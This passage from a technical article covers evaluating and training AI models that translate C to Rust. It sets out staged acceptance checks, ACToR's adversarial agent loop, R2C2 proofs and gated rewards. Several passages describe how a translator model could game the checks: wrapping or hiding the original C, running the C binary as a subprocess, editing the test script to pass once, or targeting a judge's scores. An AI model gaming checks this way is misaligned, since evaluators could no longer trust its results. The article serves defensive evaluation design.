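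Human spot checks can catch errors that the model judge misses, but only if people check enough of the code. Suppose 10 of a program's 1,000 functions are unsound. A reviewer who reads 50 at random has about a 40% chance of seeing at least one. Choosing functions that contain unsafe code, take raw pointers or have lint exceptions would improve the odds. Reviewers should also include some translations that the judge scored highly, since misleading translations are most likely to be among them.

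The most important safeguard is to consider style only after a translation has passed its tests and safety checks:

```
reward = 0                  if any test or safety check fails
         1 + w × style      otherwise
```

Here `style` ranges from 0 to 1, and `w` is its weight. If the safety checks include the call to `get(4)` under Miri, version 1 earns nothing and version 2 earns at least 1, however clumsy its code. Even an expert's example can need checking. Wallach's slides include a short, hand-written program labelled as a safe, idiomatic translation, but it doesn't compile as printed because it uses a reference to a string where Rust requires the string itself.

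Style can still matter in GRPO training however small `w` is, because `w` cancels out when every translation in a group passes the checks, as the weight on the unsafe share did. One unnecessary `return` could then decide which translation training encourages. Running Clippy's automatic fixes before scoring would remove many of these trivial differences. An evaluator could also leave style out of training and use it only to choose among translations that have passed every check. The model would then not learn to target the judge's scores, although choosing the highest-scoring of many candidates can still favour one that the judge happens to overrate.

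## Acceptance checks that are hard to game

Every measure described so far accepts at least one kind of bad translation. An evaluator can compensate by requiring a translation to pass several different checks in turn:

| Step | What it rules out | What it costs | What still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Build and test without the C | Wrappers that need the C source | A clean machine and outputs recorded in advance | A transliteration, or a copy of the C program hidden as data |
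| 2. Inspect dependencies, build scripts and linked symbols | C that arrives through a package or a precompiled library | A short review, repeated when dependencies change | A hidden copy that the program unpacks and runs |
| 3. Confine unsafe code to a declared boundary | Raw-pointer code throughout the program | Conversions at the boundary, which can slow the program | Unsound functions inside the boundary |
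| 4. Run hidden tests | Stubs and ordinary errors | Writing tests the translator never sees | Errors on inputs the tests leave out |
| 5. Search for diverging inputs by fuzzing | Many errors on unusual inputs | Hours of computing per program | Any fault the C shares |
| 6. Run undefined-behaviour checks | Memory errors that a test triggers | Slow runs, and test callers written in Rust | Unsound functions that no test exploits |
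| 7. Review the boundary and the design | False safety comments, poor design, unapproved deviations | Expert time | Whatever the reviewer misses |

Checks that take little compute run early. Before the hidden tests start, the earlier checks also establish whether the Rust code does the work itself or calls the original C, because testing a wrapper measures only the original C. Most of these checks are already in use somewhere, but no published C-to-Rust project appears to run all seven.

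### Where the code comes from, and where it is unsafe

Building without the C code, as described earlier, exposes the simplest wrappers. The second step is to check for C that enters the build another way. Build scripts and procedural macros (packages that generate Rust code) run during compilation, so the evaluator should approve each one by name.

The evaluator can then list the symbols in the compiled Rust with a tool such as `nm`. In the FFI wrapper, `buf_get` is an undefined symbol, so another file has to supply it. In the `Vec` translation with C-compatible functions, the Rust code defines `buf_get`. Any undefined symbol outside the agreed list of foreign code needs an explanation.

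For the third step, the main crate forbids unsafe code, and the agreed C-compatible functions go in a separate wrapper crate, as in Intel's IDEAS. The evaluator should also limit each of these functions to converting its arguments, calling one safe function and converting the result. Without this rule, a translator could put the whole program in the wrapper crate and leave the main crate nearly empty.

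### Hidden tests, and testing the tests

Hidden tests help only if they compare everything the program produces. C2SaferRust's translation of `head`, which prints the start of a file, loses 4,095 bytes of the file in its own acceptance test. Hassnain found that the test misses this because it sends the output to `/dev/full`, a device where every write fails. RustMap's translation of the compression program bzip2 begins every output with 5,000 zero bytes. Standard bzip2 rejects such files, but RustMap's check ran a recovery tool on them first.

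A check can also pass without making the comparison it was meant to make. VERT tests a translation with a fuzzer and then, where possible, with the model checker Kani. In one case, the C function returns n(2n − 1) and the Rust translation returns n², so for n = 3 they return 15 and 9. VERT's records list this translation as passing both checks. Hassnain found that the Kani run never reached the line that compares the two programs, and that the same was true of all 90 Kani passes in VERT's records.

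An evaluator can find gaps in a check by planting bugs in translations. Hassnain took translations that agreed with the C code, changed one operator or constant at a time, and counted how many changes the tests caught. Of the 34 translators in Hassnain's survey, only *Heimdall* (2026) had a check that its developers had tested on known-wrong translations. It translates C to Rust for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, and compares the two versions symbolically.

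The evaluator could plant a bug in the repaired raw-pointer version of the buffer by changing `i < self.len` to `i <= self.len`. Every equivalence test would still pass, because reading index 3 of a three-element buffer has no defined result in C. Only the sixth step can catch this bug, and only if it includes a call at exactly that index.

The evaluator also has to deliver the same files that passed. Hassnain tested 286 of the translations that FLOURINE released as successes. FLOURINE's own logs list 20 of them as rejected, and six of those 20 are defective.

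### ACToR: an agent that hunts for differences

For the fifth step, an evaluator can feed random inputs to both programs until a time limit expires. *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering* (2025) uses fuzzing this way and calls the result a weak equivalence check. ACToR makes the search more deliberate. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for C to Rust Translation*, use two language-model agents that take turns:

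1. The translator writes safe Rust and revises it until it passes 15 seed tests.
2. The second agent, called the discriminator, reads both programs, adapts a fuzzing script and chooses three inputs on which they differ.
3. A checker confirms that the Rust gives a different result from the C and, as described earlier, that the C's own result is stable.
4. The three inputs join the permanent test set, and the translator revises the Rust until it passes the whole set.

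The second, third and fourth steps repeat ten times. In the ten programs whose logs Li and colleagues examined, the discriminator edited its fuzzing script 127 times. Ninety-four of those edits switched the script to a different kind of input because the discriminator had judged that the script was no longer finding anything.

According to the paper's appendix, an independent validator checks that each translator submission compiles, contains no unsafe constructs and passes every test. If a submission fails, the translator has to try again. The translator may change only the Rust source, and the discriminator may change only the tests. Neither may change the C code or build scripts. The system enforces these limits by restoring all files an agent may not change after each iteration. In a copy of this design, it would be safer to restore the files before the validator runs, because otherwise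 an agent could alter the test script and pass once.

Li and colleagues used ACToR to translate 63 command-line programs with a median length of 473 lines. The translations passed over 90% of tests on average and contained no unsafe blocks. On 57 of the programs, they compared ACToR with a similar loop whose second agent wrote tests to execute more lines of the C code. ACToR's translations passed 95.1% of the other method's tests, while the other method's translations passed 58.4% of ACToR's.

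Part of that gap probably comes from the tests. ACToR keeps inputs that have already made a translation fail, so its tests are harder than ones chosen for coverage. On hand-written hidden tests for the other six programs, which give a fairer measure, ACToR raised the pass rate from 89.2% to 98.2%. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 94.7% on the same tests without the loop. The coverage-driven tests executed more of the C code, so line coverage is a poor guide to whether a test set will find translation errors.

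Translating the 57 programs cost $1,634, or about $29 each, and took about two and a half hours per program. The method works only on command-line programs that give the same output every time, not on libraries.

A Rust program could also pass the published validator by running the original C executable as a subprocess. The agents compile the C in the same workspace, and running the executable requires no unsafe code. The discriminator would never find a difference. Li and colleagues read the final translations and found nothing designed to get around the checks. The first step of the procedure would rule out this trick without anyone having to read the code.

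### What more equivalence testing cannot detect

A discriminator can't find a difference if the Rust is a wrapper around the C or an exact transliteration of it, however long it searches. It also can't find a bug that both programs share. Klaus ran the C and Rust versions of the Linux video parser on 54,019 generated inputs, which covered 93% of the branches between blocks of code. After one early mismatch was fixed, the two versions never differed, but both calculated the wrong frame size.

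Equivalence tests also miss unsound functions, because these fail on inputs that the tests have to leave out. In the sixth step, the evaluator therefore writes short safe Rust programs to try to misuse each public function, with bad indexes, freed data or several threads, and runs them under Miri. Release builds need testing too, and Bun's audit rule reflects this.

The reviewer in the last step can then focus on what the tools can't check. For the buffer, the reviewer reads a dozen lines of wrapper code, checks that nothing outside the module can change the length, and approves the record of what `get` does with a bad index. If unsafe code were spread throughout the program, the reviewer would have to read all of it.

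### Proving that a translation is correct

A proof can cover every input, including those that no fuzzer tries. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* presents R2C2, a tool that compiles the C and the Rust to LLVM IR, an intermediate language that both compilers use. R2C2 gives the two programs the same abstract input, such as a list of integers, stored as each language requires. The goal is to prove that the Rust can do only what the C could also do. A language-model agent writes the proof and the proof assistant Rocq checks it, so nobody has to trust the agent. The agent can't weaken the theorem or add assumptions.

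R2C2 proved 486 of 519 translations correct. Each attempt took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. It also found three real differences between the C and the Rust. In one, the C stores a string's length in a 32-bit integer, so it treats a string of 2³² + 3 characters as having three. The Rust also truncates the length but then loops over the whole string and panics. Random testing would be very unlikely to try a string of more than four billion characters.

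The tool also reported 23 false differences, mostly because compilation had given a definite result to a signed overflow that C leaves undefined. VERT gave more false alarms on the same programs. Of the 486 translations that R2C2 proved correct, VERT passed 152, wrongly reported a difference in 120 and reached no result for the rest. An evaluator who required VERT's approval would have rejected more than two-thirds of these translations.

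The programs averaged only 13 lines. A 312-line image library took 12.6 hours for its file-reading code and 7 hours for its file-writing code, so proofs of whole applications are probably still slow.

A proof also covers only what its specification includes. R2C2 lets the user restrict the inputs, for example to positive integers, and the theorem then guarantees nothing about other inputs. R2C2 relies on hand-written models of 49 Rust library functions, handles one public function at a time, and supports only a few file operations.

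The raw-pointer `buf_get` in principle meets the definition of a correct translation, because the C function's behavior at index 4 is undefined. R2C2 assumes that the translation uses only safe Rust, so the evaluator has to confirm this separately. A proof of equivalence can replace only the fourth and fifth steps of the procedure.

Proofs of memory safety leave out different things. Klaus's team translated the Rust video parser into Lean, another proof assistant, and proved that no input causes undefined behaviour. Safe Rust already guarantees most of this. As of August 2026, the team had not finished proving a more demanding theorem, that well-formed input never causes a panic. They had proved its central part, that the parser never reserves less space than it later fills. Reserving too little space was the error behind the 2024 vulnerability.

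An AI prover had refuted the team's first version of that statement by finding a case where a counter overflowed, so even a specification that looks obvious can be wrong. The frame size isn't in either theorem, so the team could prove both and the size would still be wrong.

### Four buffers under the procedure

An evaluator can test the whole procedure by submitting known cheats. Suppose the buffer library must replace the C one in place, so the declared boundary contains three exported functions. The good translation is the `Vec` version with those functions in a separate crate. Each check below runs independently, even if an earlier one has already failed:

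| Check | FFI wrapper | Transliteration | Unsound wrapper | Good translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build without the C | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Dependencies, build scripts, symbols | Fails: the build script compiles `buf.c` | Passes: needs only C's memory functions | Passes | Passes |
| Unsafe code within the boundary | Fails | Fails | Fails, unless the translator puts the whole type in the boundary crate | Passes |
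| Hidden tests | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Fuzzing where the C has defined behaviour | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Undefined-behaviour checks at index 4 | Fails under AddressSanitizer; Miri can't follow the C | Fails, but only through an unsafe call | Fails when called from safe code | Passes |
| Review | Fails: no translated design | Fails: raw pointers throughout | Fails: nothing checks the index | Passes, with the result for a bad index recorded |

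All four versions pass the hidden tests and the fuzzer, so every rejection comes from another check. Those two checks are still necessary, because a `Vec` translation whose `push` silently dropped every fifth number would pass the first three checks and run without error under Miri.

### Gates and weighted sums

The same checks can serve as a training reward, either added together or as gates, where failing one check removes the reward. In a weighted sum, a high test score can make up for a safety failure. Suppose the tests count for 90% of the reward and a pass-or-fail safety check for 10%. An unsound translation that passes every test earns 0.90. A safe one that passes 85% of the tests earns 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1, or 0.865. The unsound translation scores higher whenever the safe one passes fewer than about 89% of the tests. A gate removes this trade:

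```
reward = pass rate   if every safety check passes
         0           otherwise
```

Experiments on other tasks support gates. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems correctly and briefly. The model learned brevity first because it was easier, and halving the weight on brevity changed little. When they rewarded brevity only for correct answers, accuracy on one set of competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7% under their training method, but the share of answers exceeding the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

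Multiplying two scores gives a softer gate. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that this is the same as a gate when the main reward is either 0 or 1, and reports that hard thresholds on continuous rewards made training less stable. For translation, the choice of score matters more than how soft the gate is. Multiplying the pass rate of each of the three invented programs from the penalty calculation by its fraction of code that is not unsafe gives 0.90 for the safe program, 0.30 for the transliteration and 0.98 for the program with unsound wrappers. The unsound program again scores highest, because its small unsafe share barely lowers the product. The gate needs a yes-or-no result, such as whether Miri reported an error.

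### When a gate leaves nothing to learn from

Gates make rewards rare, because a translation must pass every check to earn one. If a translation has an independent 50% chance of passing each of five checks, it has about a 3% chance of passing them all. The chance that all eight translations in a group get zero reward is then 78%, and the model learns nothing from such a group under GRPO. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems on which the model almost never succeeds the "dead zone".

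Keeping partial credit for tests, as in the formula above, helps once the model can write code that passes the safety checks. Other methods make success more likely early in training. *Max Out GRPO Signal* starts the model partway through a reference solution. A translation trainer could similarly supply the safe Rust types and signatures, as CRUST-Bench does, and remove them later.

*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) gives hints when every unaided attempt fails. If each unaided attempt has a 3% chance of success and each revision with a hint has a 30% chance, replacing two of eight unaided attempts with such revisions raises the probability of at least one success from 22% to about 60%. For a translator, the hint could be Miri's error message.

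*VeriGate* (2026) instead uses a learned score for individual reasoning steps, but only when the main reward can't distinguish the attempts. This limits how often a model can benefit from exploiting flaws in the learned score. These methods come from other tasks, mostly mathematics, and no one appears to have tried them on C-to-Rust translation with safety gates.

Gates can also cause trouble when all the model's answers are correct. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) considers a group of eight correct answers, one of which has a secondary score 0.01 lower than the rest. Under Liu and colleagues' method, that answer gets −2.47 before the final scaling, while a wrong answer in a group that is half right gets only −1.87. A correct translation with one clumsy line could therefore get a larger penalty than one that doesn't work. Leng and colleagues give equal secondary scores to all answers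 with a perfect main score, which removes the problem but also stops the model from learning about style from groups where every answer is correct.

An agent that revises its code without training has less trouble with rare rewards, because each failed check comes with an explanation. But every explanation reveals part of the check. The evaluator can safely explain a forbidden symbol or an unsafe block outside the boundary, because the translator already knows those rules. If it explains why a hidden test failed, however, the test is no longer hidden. ACToR avoids this problem by giving the translator new failing inputs in every round, while Li and colleagues measure the final result on tests that neither agent has seen.
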